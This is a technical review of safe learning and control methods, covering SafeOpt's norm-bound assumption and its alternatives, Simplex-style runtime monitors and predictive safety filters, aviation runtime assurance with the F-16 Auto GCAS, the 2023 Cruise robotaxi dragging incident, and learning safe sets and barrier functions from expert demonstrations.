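*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can supply $B$ for a real machine, and that SafeOpt's guarantee therefore doesn't carry over to practice. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) restates the argument for control engineers.

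Fiedler and colleagues observe that SafeOpt's safety depends on the value of $B$. Most learning theory needs only the assumption that the target function belongs to the RKHS, which is often harmless, but SafeOpt needs a value for $B$ to compute its confidence band. As far as they know, every implementation had avoided the problem by fixing the band's width by hand at two, three or four standard deviations, none of which the proof covers.

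The next premise is that engineers can't derive $B$ from what they know. Mathematicians can express the norm in many ways, such as a kind of energy that penalizes rapid oscillation for some kernels, or a weighted sum over basis functions for others. These descriptions help with intuition, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no realistic case where anyone has used one to turn engineering knowledge into a numerical upper bound. Engineers also can't find $B$ by trial and error, because the trials would already have to be safe.

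This premise is that nobody has found a method, which is weaker than a proof that none exists. Wenzel and colleagues repeat it in 2026, but two of the three authors, including Fiedler, had worked on the problem before, so this is hardly independent confirmation. Still, a method that worked would be easy to publish, and later work has mostly continued to assume a norm bound. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) and *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) both treat the bound as known. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) notes that most algorithms still use a fixed width.

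The rest of the argument is that a wrong $B$ does harm whether it is too large or too small. Fiedler and colleagues tested this in simulation. They generated 100 one-dimensional functions with a norm of exactly 10 and chose a safety threshold for each, so that some settings were safe and others weren't. They then ran each algorithm 10,000 times per function, with 20 trials per run and fresh noise each time. All versions received a correct limit on the function's slope. Where SafeOpt used a norm bound, $\delta$ was 1%. Final performance is how far the algorithm got from the safety threshold towards the function's best value, as a share of the full distance.

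| Method | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation | Same, for the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, two standard deviations | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 2.5$ (too small) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 10$ (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 20$ (too large) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

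The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, so the average violation rate isn't enough to judge a bound. In the row for $B = 2.5$, the average is below the permitted 1%, but the rate for one function was 13%. An operator has only one machine and doesn't know whether it resembles the average function or the worst one.

Even the correct bound prevented almost a third of the runs from starting, because the confidence band at the seed was too wide. In these simulations the model assumed a noise variance of 0.01, so after one reading the standard deviation at the seed is about 0.1, compared with 1 before any data. With $B = 10$ the band extends about 1.0 to each side, and SafeOpt can't certify any neighbour unless the seed clears the limit by more than that. The required margin is about 2.0 with $B = 20$ and 0.2 with the two-standard-deviation rule. More readings at the seed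 narrow the band, but only slowly. Choosing a huge $B$ as a precaution therefore doesn't work, and an engineer without a rough idea of the norm can't tell which values are too large.

The violation rates depend on the chosen norm of 10. If a real machine's response had a norm of 1, a band of two standard deviations could be ample, as it apparently was for the drone in the previous section. Fiedler and colleagues accept that these methods have worked on real hardware, but conclude that SafeOpt, as people run it in practice, is a cautious optimizer without a guarantee of zero violations. That seems right, and a cautious optimizer may be enough for a drone that can survive a crash.

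### Replacing the norm with a slope

Fiedler and colleagues propose to take the Gaussian process out of the safety decision altogether. Their method, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), needs SafeOpt's slope limit $L$ (a Lipschitz constant) and a limit $E$ on the measurement error. After a reading $y$ at setting $x$, it certifies every setting $x'$ for which

$$y + E + L\,d(x,x') \le 0 .$$

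The true value at $x$ is at most $y+E$, and it can rise by at most $L\,d(x,x')$ between $x$ and $x'$. So if $L$ and $E$ are correct and the seeds are safe, no trial violates the limit, and this guarantee has no failure probability $\delta$. The temperature example in the previous section followed the same rule.

The Gaussian process still determines which certified setting is tried next, so a wrong lengthscale may slow the search but does not make it unsafe. SafeOpt lacks this protection. When Fiedler and colleagues gave its model a lengthscale four times too long, safety violations occurred even though they used the norm bound computed for the true kernel.

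In the table, LoSBO has no violations and the best performance. But Fiedler and colleagues obtained the slope limit $L$ by evaluating each function on a fine grid and adding 10%, which nobody can do on a real machine. When they tested wrong parameters, they changed the kernel and its lengthscale but kept $L$ correct. The simulations therefore show that LoSBO works well when given a good slope limit, but they don't test whether anyone can find one. There is also no proof that LoSBO explores far enough to find a good setting, although it did so in every experiment.

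The original SafeOpt already assumed the slope bound $L$, so LoSBO removes one of its assumptions and adds only the hard limit on noise. Compared with the popular variants that had dropped $L$, LoSBO replaces one unknown with another. In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) object that the slope bound and the noise limit are usually unknown too. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) also describes an upper bound on the slope as "not trivial" to determine. Estimating it from trials is circular, since those trials must already be safe.

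People who run machines can discuss a slope, which is an advantage. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving the slope limit from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. As in the temperature example, readings can also show that the limit is wrong, in this case if two of them differ by more than $L\,d + 2E$. The slope limit has to hold only at settings that satisfy the constraint. A reading that changes without jumps must reach the constraint's threshold before violating it, so its steepness beyond that point doesn't matter.

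For the proton accelerator, an operator could probably justify a value of $L$ for one magnet, since the tuning ranges already reflect knowledge about slope. With 16 magnets, $L$ has to be larger. If each magnet alone can change a reading by at most $L_1$ per unit, moving all of them together can change it by up to $\sqrt{16}\,L_1 = 4L_1$ per unit of distance, so the radius of each certified region shrinks to a quarter of its single-magnet value. The noise limit $E$ is harder to justify, since a stray burst of beam loss could exceed any $E$ small enough to be useful.

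Controller gains are a worse case. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the system $x_{k+1} = a x_k$, which settles when $a = 0.9999$ and grows without bound when $a = 1.0001$. If the system starts at 1 and runs for 100,000 steps, its final value near $a = 0.999$ is practically zero and hardly depends on $a$, but at $a = 1$ it rises at a rate of 100,000 per unit of $a$. An engineer who measured the slope only among comfortably stable settings would get a figure near zero, and LoSBO would then certify settings that make the system unstable. For a drone, then, $L$ would have to come from a model of how the drone loses stability. Fiedler and colleagues were working on an application to a car's tracking controller in 2025. That case is more promising because carmakers have detailed simulators, though errors in a simulator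 can carry over to the slope taken from it.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues kept the norm and tried to estimate it during the search from the readings so far. In their 2024 method, PACSBO, a neural network trained on artificial functions with known norms predicts the norm from the fitted model and the density of the data. PACSBO then generates many random functions that pass through the readings, up to noise, and computes their norms. If $B$ is less than the average of these norms plus a statistical margin, PACSBO raises $B$ by a safety factor.

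In a test on a function with norm 1, the required $B$ was 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. So the band starts wide and narrows with more readings, which a fixed guess can't do. PACSBO also estimates separate norms for smaller regions around the data, since a function may be smooth near the seed and vary sharply elsewhere. On a real rotary pendulum, it tried 15 settings without a failure.

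The method replaces the known bound with the assumption that its random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the true function. Tokmak and colleagues explain that this assumption can fail when the true norm is very large, there are few readings, and the range from which the method draws its random coefficients is too narrow. Those are roughly the conditions at the start of tuning a difficult machine. The 2024 paper left the proof of safety to future work.

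The 2025 successor supplies that proof and changes the estimate. It generates 1,000 random functions, discards some of those with the largest norms, and sets $B$ to the largest remaining norm or the network's prediction, whichever is higher. The published parameters allow it to discard just under 80 functions, which puts the largest remaining norm at about the 92nd percentile. In a check on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for two.

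With the same parameters, the theorem guarantees with 99% confidence that a whole run is safe with probability at least $0.9 \times 0.99$, or about 89%. That is a weak guarantee for a machine that can break, although an operator could require a stronger one and accept a larger $B$.

The theorem rests on a new assumption, that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random ones are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that a machine's response is fixed, that nobody has access to the distribution it was drawn from, and that the random functions amount to a prior imposed by the designer. The check on 200 functions can't test this assumption, because those functions were generated in much the same way as the random ones.

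The recipe also restricts the norm more than its upper limit of 500 suggests. It adds up 500 copies of the kernel with random coefficients between $-1$ and $1$. Coefficients with random signs largely cancel, so a typical function has a norm of about $\sqrt{500/3} \approx 13$ before any readings constrain it. If a machine's response had a norm of 50, the method would need readings that revealed it, but the response may well get rough outside the safe set, where the method doesn't take readings.

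The experiments are still encouraging. In six simulated control tasks, Tokmak and colleagues trained a controller, changed the simulator (for instance, by adding wind to a lunar lander) and used the method to correct the controller. The method had no safety violations. SafeOpt with a small norm bound often had violations, including lander crashes, and with a large bound it mostly explored too little or stopped early. On the pendulum, the new method ran 30 safe trials from a single seed. An engineer could cite these trials as evidence that the default recipe suits pendulums, but it is hard to see how they could defend the assumption itself, because they cannot tell from the facts about a pendulum how many copies of a kernel its performance curve contains.

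Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm on a firmer basis. They fit the function on denser and denser sets of points and track the norm of the fit as it rises. If the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the norm levels off at a predictable rate, so one can extrapolate to its limit. Suppose the squared norm is 84 when the points are 0.4 apart, 92 at 0.2 and 96 at 0.1. The increase halves from 8 to 4, and if it keeps halving, the squared norm approaches 100, which gives a norm of 10. The new assumption is this extra smoothness, though one need not know its exact degree. The points must also be dense enough for the norm to follow this pattern.

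But this requires noise-free readings and safe access to the whole range of settings. An engineer has both when the function is a computer program, such as a slow controller that a faster approximation will replace, but has neither with the accelerator or the pendulum. The engineer could use the method to estimate the norm in a simulator of such a machine, but would then have to argue that the real response is no rougher than the simulated one.

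### Taking the prior from similar machines

Tokmak and colleagues invent a population of functions and assume that the machine belongs to it. Sometimes a real population exists, as when a manufacturer has tuned many motors of one model. The manufacturer can use those runs to choose the kernel, the lengthscale or the slope limit for the next motor. Learning a prior from related tasks is called meta-learning, and Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues proposed it for this purpose in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2022). *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024) cites that paper alongside other work on transferring knowledge between tasks.

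Using data from earlier machines assumes that the new one resembles them. In the simplest version, the manufacturer records the steepest slope found on each of $n$ motors and uses the largest as $L$ for the next. If the new motor is no more likely than any of the others to be the steepest, the chance that it exceeds this limit is at most $1/(n+1)$. That is about 5% with 20 motors and 1% with 99. A more elaborate learned prior may use the data better, but it still needs enough comparable machines.

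The old runs must also include data from near the limits. If every earlier motor stayed well within its limits, it is hard to estimate from the records how steeply the readings rise close to them. A manufacturer can fix this by driving a few test motors past the limit on a bench, where a violation does little harm.

For a mass-produced motor, an engineer could defend the assumption with production records and bench tests, as long as the next motor comes off the same line and does similar work. The high-power proton accelerator is one of a kind, so its operators would have to treat past runs of the same machine as the related tasks and argue that the machine hasn't changed in between. Clinicians using spinal stimulation can learn from earlier patients, but injuries differ far more than motors do, and a clinic may not have treated 99 people with similar injuries.

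## When can a hand-built controller serve as the safe baseline?

Engineers have for years trusted hand-written controllers on many machines that nobody could describe with a slope limit or a norm bound. A learner can run such a machine with the old controller ready to take over before the learner violates a limit that applies at every step. Engineers used this arrangement long before safe reinforcement learning, with new software or a human pilot in the learner's place.

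### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a new, complex controller runs the machine, a simple one stays in reserve, and a monitor decides which of them is in control. The idea grew out of the risk of upgrades. Factories and armed forces kept outdated computers in service because a faulty replacement could stop production or cause a disaster. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, says the system retains the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the complex one.

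A program can sort a list with a fast routine that nobody has verified, then use a short checker to confirm that the result is complete and in order. If the check fails, a slow routine that has been proved correct starts again from the original list. The output is right whatever the fast routine does, so nobody has to understand that routine. According to Foo's presentation of *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha's main conclusion is that a system needs a simple, reliable core, and that this matters more than having many different components.

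The trusted controller has to start from whatever state the machine is in when it takes over. If a bad action has put an aircraft into a steep dive, the controller has to start from the dive, whereas a backup sorting program can start again from the original list. The monitor therefore has to consider what state the machine could be in by the time the trusted controller takes over.

### When the monitor must switch

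In each cycle, a monitor of this kind does the following.

1. It reads the sensors and estimates the state as $\hat{x}$.
2. It works out every state that the machine could reach before the trusted controller could take over, if the learner stays in control for one more cycle.
3. If the trusted controller could keep the machine within its limits from all of those states, the learner's action goes ahead.
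4. Otherwise the trusted controller takes over, and it keeps control until the machine is well clear of danger. Without that extra distance, the two controllers could alternate rapidly at the boundary.

For this to work, the trusted controller $\pi_b$ needs an invariant set $S$ that contains no unsafe states. $S$ must remain invariant under any disturbance that can occur, even when $\pi_b$ receives readings as inaccurate as the real ones. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the estimated state, $\Delta$ the time between checks, and $\tau$ the time a takeover needs to have an effect. Write $R_T(x)$ for all the states that the machine can pass through within time $T$ from $x$, under any action that the actuators allow. The monitor may leave the learner in control only if

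$$R_{\Delta+\tau}(x) \subseteq S \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x-\hat{x}\| \le \varepsilon .$$

If this check passes now and fails next time, the trusted controller takes over at most $\Delta+\tau$ after the check that passed. The machine has stayed inside $S$ until then, and the trusted controller keeps it there. So if the first check passes, the machine never violates the limit, however bad the learner is. The tank's rule $|x+u| \le 0.8$ was a check of this kind with a perfect sensor. If the level reading could be off by 0.1, the monitor would have to tighten the rule to 0.7.

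Delay and error can take up a lot of room. Imagine a car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, with a trusted controller that simply brakes. At speed $v$ and braking rate $b$ it needs a distance of $v^2/2b$. If the learner can still accelerate at rate $a$ for a time $T = \Delta + \tau$, the monitor must switch while the distance is at least

$$vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b} .$$

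| What the monitor allows for | Distance at which it must switch |
|---|---|
| Braking at 5 m/s², with no delay or error | 40 m |
| Also a delay of 0.5 s, with the learner accelerating at 2 m/s² | 54 m |
| Also errors of 2 m in distance and 0.5 m/s in speed | 59 m |
| Also a wet road that reduces braking to 4 m/s² | 70 m |

An engineer can measure the delay and the sensor errors on the car. The braking rate depends on the road, and assuming a worst case for it amounts to a small dynamics prior. A hand-built controller reduces, but does not eliminate, what the designer has to know about the dynamics.

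### A clean record is not enough

When people trust an old controller, it is usually because it has run for years without an accident. That record is evidence that the controller keeps the system safe when it starts from the states it normally operates in. A fallback must also keep the system safe when it starts from states that a learner may bring it to.

Suppose a cautious driving controller starts braking 100 metres before any obstacle and never brakes harder than 3 m/s². It can stop from 20 m/s in 67 metres, so it has never hit anything. A learner then drives at 20 m/s to within 50 metres of an obstacle before the monitor returns control to the original controller. That controller still brakes at only 3 m/s², so it hits the obstacle at 10 m/s.

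A thousand independent runs without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for runs that start the way those did. If the old controller never let the car get within 50 metres at full speed, the record contains no evidence about what happens there, and collecting more of the same runs won't add any.

A designer can restrict the learner to states from which the old controller has already recovered, though this may leave little room for improvement. The designer can also compute an invariant set from a physics model with an error bound, or engineers can deliberately put the machine into bad states and test whether the controller recovers. SOOPER has the same handover problem, but it limits expected total cost, and its switching rule compares costs instead of states.

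### Searching for a way back

In Simplex, the trusted controller's invariant set limits where the learner can go. If the controller can only hold a drone in a hover, that set may be tiny. Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger's predictive safety filter, which they introduced in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), gets around this by planning a route back. In outline, the filter takes the learner's proposed action $a$ and solves

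$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = \mu(x_k,u_k), \quad h(x_k) \le -m_k, \quad x_N \in S_f .$$

Here $\mu$ is a model of the machine, and $h$ is positive in unsafe states. The margins $m_k$ usually grow with $k$ because prediction errors build up. The terminal set $S_f$ is invariant under a simple controller, such as one that keeps a drone in a steady hover or a car at a standstill.

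The machine carries out only the first action, $u_0$. If $a$ already leaves a safe route to $S_f$, then $u_0 = a$. Otherwise, the filter picks the action closest to $a$ that does leave one. The filter plans again at the next step. If it can't find a new plan, the machine takes the next action from the old one, and can keep doing so until it reaches $S_f$, where the simple controller takes over. If the margins are correct, one successful plan at the start is enough to keep the machine safe from then on.

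This gives the learner far more freedom, but the designer has to supply a model that is accurate over the whole plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail by leaving the machine in a state from which no plan meets the constraints. They add a second planning problem with soft constraints, which a plan may violate at a penalty. This second problem always has a solution, and it brings the machine back over time to where the original filter works. They demonstrated this with numerical examples. The machine may violate the constraints on the way back, so the recovery limits the damage from a wrong model but doesn't restore the zero-violation guarantee.

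Related methods differ mainly in how they run the check. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) cites work on shields, which block actions that could take a machine out of a safe set, and on control barrier functions, which limit how fast the machine may approach the set's edge.

### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this kind of arrangement runtime assurance. The standards organisation ASTM first published its standard F3269 in 2017 as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*. The edition that ASTM lists as active, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft systems in general. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance. In design-time assurance, developers show before flight that a function behaves correctly, which few people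 know how to do for a large neural network.

The scrutiny shifts to the monitor and the fallback. According to the AI Standards Hub's summary, both must meet the level of design assurance set by a safety assessment, and the standard includes requirements and best practices for determining safe boundaries. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who explained the reasons for the second edition, include engineers from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration, so the idea has reached manufacturers and regulators.

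Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the first edition of the ASTM standard to machine learning, with the learned component as the complex function. According to the slides, the component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture keeps this from affecting safety. That is true only if the boundaries are right. ASTM can require an applicant to justify the boundary, but the evidence still has to come from a model or from tests of the particular aircraft.

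### The F-16 that pulls itself up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is probably the best-documented fallback of this kind in service. It is designed to keep pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground, which often happens because they have lost consciousness or become disoriented. The designers had to assume that the pilot could put the aircraft into almost any attitude, which is also the right assumption about a learner.

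The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the system with Lockheed Martin. It combines the aircraft's GPS position with a digital terrain map and starts a recovery at the last moment when one can still succeed. The aircraft rolls its wings level and pulls up. In effect, the system performs the same check as a predictive filter, but with a single fixed plan, and acts when the predicted recovery path comes within a buffer distance of the ground.

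The designers put "do no harm" first, "do not impede the pilot" second and "prevent collisions" third. They ranked the system's main purpose last because earlier warning systems had to sound early enough for a pilot to react and pull up, and often sounded when nothing was wrong. A jet flying at 250 metres per second in a 30-degree dive loses 125 metres of height every second, so each second of reaction time raises the height at which the warning must sound by 125 metres. An automatic recovery removes the pilot's share of the delay $\tau$, so it can start much later.

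The test crews dealt with the handover problem by testing the recoveries in flight. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports more than 2,000 automatic recoveries for the 2010 test project, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reports about 1,600 in 141 flight hours. Engineers then adjusted the trajectory predictions, recoveries and altitude buffers to protect the aircraft in more situations and reduce unnecessary activations. The last test flight crossed Death Valley and the Sierra Nevada, partly to check whether a pilot could fly low without what Wright-Patterson Air Force Base calls "nuisance fly-ups".

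The Air Force began fitting F-16s with Auto GCAS in 2014. AFRL had counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved by July 2020, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page now lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Few methods for safe learning have a record of success in real emergencies. But a count of saves leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this type, but this is the developer's own figure.

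Air forces are still adopting it. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers. Taiwan plans to equip all its F-16Vs by the end of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). Taiwanese lawmakers had pressed for this after an F-16V disappeared on a training flight in January 2026. The air force has said that a computer failure could have caused that crash. If so, a fallback that depends on the aircraft's computers might not have helped.

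### The car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The second movement was a fallback manoeuvre. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise explained that after a collision its cars would either pull over out of traffic or stay where they were, depending on who or what else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The pull-over was supposed to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that this industry term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the risk needn't be minimal.

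Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed what went wrong in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission. Just before the impact, the collision system's lidar sensors detected little of the pedestrian except one raised leg. The system located her at the side of the car, so the car pulled over instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered. The car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane.

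Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. A camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the car never classified or tracked them after the impact. Her body resisted the car's motion, and one rear wheel turned differently from the others. The car treated this mismatch as a malfunction and stopped, coming to rest 8.8 seconds after first hitting her.

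Pulling over is a reasonable fallback if nobody is under the car. The monitor was supposed to detect that someone was, but it used the same object tracking that had just lost the pedestrian. A monitor that shares its sensors with the system it supervises is likely to fail when that system does. The wheel-speed check worked because it used different data, although it wasn't designed to detect a trapped person.

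The quick takeover also did harm here. The F-16 has to act at once because it can't stop in the air, but the car had already stopped. Remote operators connected within five seconds of the impact and saw the car already pulling over. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for such help, and shouldn't move until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it. He suggests that the designers may have favoured moving because of criticism of earlier incidents in which stranded robotaxis blocked traffic.

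Cruise's record before the crash was unlikely to reveal the defect. According to the report, this was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its driverless cars in over five million miles. Cruise later estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles, Fox Business reported. At those rates, a fleet with this defect would have a 61% to 95% chance of driving five million miles without such a collision.

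Nearly all of this evidence comes from Cruise's side. Exponent relied on data that Cruise supplied, and Smith (2024) notes that the law firm behind the main report had both Cruise and General Motors as clients. Exponent's account of the pull-over is easier to believe because it is unflattering to Cruise, but its conclusion that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact deserves more caution. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and wrote an update that it said would have kept the car where it was.

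### When the fallback acts too often

Stopping isn't always safe either. In 2024, Cruise issued another recall, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, because its cars could brake unexpectedly and be hit by a vehicle close behind. The US road safety regulator had opened an investigation in December 2022 into the cars' hard braking.

False alarms add up because a monitor makes so many checks. If it checks ten times a second and wrongly detects danger once in a million checks, it triggers an unnecessary takeover about every 28 hours. If real danger arises once in 10,000 hours, there are about 360 unnecessary takeovers for each necessary one. The machine would then be safer without the fallback if more than one in 360 unnecessary takeovers caused an accident as bad as the one the fallback prevents. This is a good reason to put "do no harm" first, as the Auto GCAS designers did.

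People also stop using a fallback that interrupts them. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS depended partly on whether it avoided nuisance activations and recovered the aircraft much as they would have. A pilot who doesn't trust the system may want to switch it off, which would remove its protection.

A learner can't switch off its fallback, but early takeovers still reduce the data it collects. In the braking example, a monitor that always assumes a wet road keeps the learner from getting within 70 metres of an obstacle at 20 metres per second, so it learns nothing about driving closer at that speed. The learner may also learn something false if the log pairs its proposed action with the result of the fallback's action, because a dangerous proposal will then appear to have ended well. Engineers can avoid this by recording the executed action and marking each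 takeover.

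## What do expert demonstrations show about what is safe?

Some machines have no trusted controller but do have skilled operators. A demonstration is a recording of one of these operators at work. It contains the states the machine passed through and, usually, the actions the operator chose.

How a designer can use a demonstration depends on what else the designer knows. If the designer knows the safety limit and the machine can repeat the expert's actions, the states the expert visited can serve as an initial safe set. If the designer also has a good model of the machine, they can fit a function that defines an invariant set around the expert's paths. If nobody can write the limit down, the designer can try to infer it from what the expert avoided.

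### Returning to an earlier lap

Every plan in the predictive safety filter must end somewhere safe, such as a standstill. Requiring a standstill would force a racing car to drive slowly enough to stop within the few steps it can plan. In learning model predictive control, each plan may end instead in a state the car has already driven through. *Autonomous Racing using Learning Model Predictive Control* (2016) defines the safe set as every state from every successful lap. The car reached the finish line from each of these states without leaving the track, so if it returns to one, it can repeat the recorded steering and throttle from there.

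The controller in *Learning How to Autonomously Race a Car* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2019) needs a completed lap to start with, which may be a slow one. It stores the states of that lap and the time the car still needed to reach the finish from each state. To save computing time, it uses only the stored states near the point on the track where the new plan is likely to end.

On the next lap, the controller plans a short way ahead. The plan must end in a stored state or in a weighted average of neighbouring ones. The controller picks the plan with the shortest total time to the finish, including the stored time from the plan's end. The car carries out the first action and the controller plans again. A stored state includes the car's speed, so the car may exceed its earlier speeds only if it can slow back down to one of them by the end of the plan. Each lap adds faster states, so the car gradually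 gets faster from lap to lap. On a research car at Berkeley, the lap time fell until it settled, by which point the car was driving at the limit of its handling.

The weighted averages are states that the car may never have visited. Rosolia and Borrelli justify using them when the dynamics are linear, or when a linear model is a good approximation across the neighbouring states. The set of permitted states must also be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two permitted states is also permitted. A track measured from its centre line has this property, because if the points one metre to the left and right of the line are on the track, so is the line itself. But if there is a cone in the middle of the track and earlier laps passed on both sides of it, the average could lie on the cone.

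The controller also gets part of its model from the laps. It uses geometry to calculate the car's position from its velocities, and predicts those velocities by regression on nearby stored data. The regression gives a best fit without the error bound that a stronger dynamics prior would include.

A lap also shows only one outcome, and the same steering may end differently in a gust of wind. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) extends the approach to dynamics with random disturbances. The robot may explore outside the states from which it has completed its task, as long as it approximately keeps the ability to return to them. The theoretical guarantees assume that the dynamics, including their randomness, are known.

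### Fitting a barrier around the expert's paths

A control barrier function $\phi$ assigns every state a number, which is positive inside the region to be certified and negative outside it. (This is the reverse of $h$, which is positive in unsafe states.) In every state, some available action $u$ must satisfy

$$\nabla\phi(x)\cdot f(x,u) \;\ge\; -\alpha\,\phi(x),$$

where $f(x,u)$ is the rate at which the state changes. The left side is then the rate at which $\phi$ changes. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, $\phi$ may fall at a rate of at most half its current value per second, so it falls ever more slowly near the edge and never drops below zero. A controller that keeps to such actions never leaves the region.

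A suitable $\phi$ is hard to write by hand. For two aircraft, "stay 500 metres apart" is not enough, because if they are 501 metres apart and heading for each other, they may have no action left that keeps them at least 500 metres apart. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) fits $\phi$ to data instead. The method assumes a known safety limit, known dynamics and a set of expert states $x_i$ with the expert's actions $u_i$.

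1. They draw a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around each expert state. Together the balls form the region where the expert has shown what to do.
2. They wrap this region in a thin layer, have a computer fill the layer with sample points, and label those points unsafe. Nobody has to go there.
3. They look for a function, as smooth as possible, that is clearly positive at expert states well inside the region and clearly negative in the layer. It must also satisfy the barrier condition at every expert state, with the expert's own action and a margin $\gamma$ to spare.
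4. They check that the points lie close enough together. If the gap between the two sides of the condition changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the condition holds throughout the region when $\epsilon \le \gamma/L$. Similar checks cover the positive and negative labels.

If all the checks pass, the certified region is provably invariant. The slope limit $L$ is easier to justify here than in SafeOpt, where it applies to a response that nobody has measured. Here $\phi$ and the model are formulas an engineer can analyse. However, Robey and colleagues know of no general way except sampling to bound the slope of a neural network's gradient.

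The number of points needed is a bigger obstacle. If points must be a fiftieth of the region's width apart, a full grid has 2,500 points in two dimensions and about 16 billion in six. Experts keep to a small part of the space, so fewer points are needed, but the certified region is also small.

In a two-dimensional test, the only safety limit was that neither coordinate exceed 1. The expert, another controller, circled the origin at distances between about 0.27 and 0.33. The method certified a ring from roughly 0.23 to 0.40 as safe, but wrongly labelled some points inside the ring's hole as unsafe. Robey and colleagues describe an extension that removes such labels if the machine can't get from the hole to real danger without crossing the certified ring.

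They confirmed every condition of their theorem in that example. Their other test used two simulated aircraft, with six state variables in total, that had to stay at least 0.5 units apart. One set of demonstrations came from 400 runs of a controller that already used a barrier function, and another came from people steering both aircraft in a browser game. In the test, the aircraft started on opposite sides of a circle and would have collided under their ordinary controllers. Barriers learned from either data set kept the aircraft separated for every starting position. The human data make this the more convincing test, because the controller's demonstrations already reflected a barrier function that the learned one could copy.

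Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) relaxed the need for an exact model in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*. Their method accepts error bounds on the dynamics and measurements instead, and they tested it in a driving simulator with camera images.

### Inferring the limit from what experts avoid

Robey and colleagues knew how far apart the aircraft had to stay. The room a driver should leave a wobbling cyclist is hard to specify, even though good drivers leave it. Inverse constraint learning is an attempt to infer such limits from behaviour. If experts repeatedly pass up an option that would have served them better, a constraint probably ruled it out.

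Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a calculation. They assume that an expert chooses a path $\xi$ with a probability that grows with its reward $R(\xi)$. If $C$ is the set of forbidden states and actions, the probability of the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ is

$$P(\mathcal{D}\mid C) = \prod_{\xi\in\mathcal{D}} \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi\ \text{allowed by}\ C} e^{R(\xi)} ,$$

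provided that $C$ rules out none of them. Forbidding more paths makes $Z(C)$ smaller and the demonstrations more probable.

Suppose that, with no rule, 60% of walkers would cut across a lawn, 38% would take the path beside it and 2% would take a detour. Now suppose ten walkers all take the path. Forbidding the lawn makes that outcome about 9,500 times more probable than it would be with no rule. Forbidding the detour as well makes it another 1.7 times more probable, even though ten walkers would quite likely have skipped the detour anyway.

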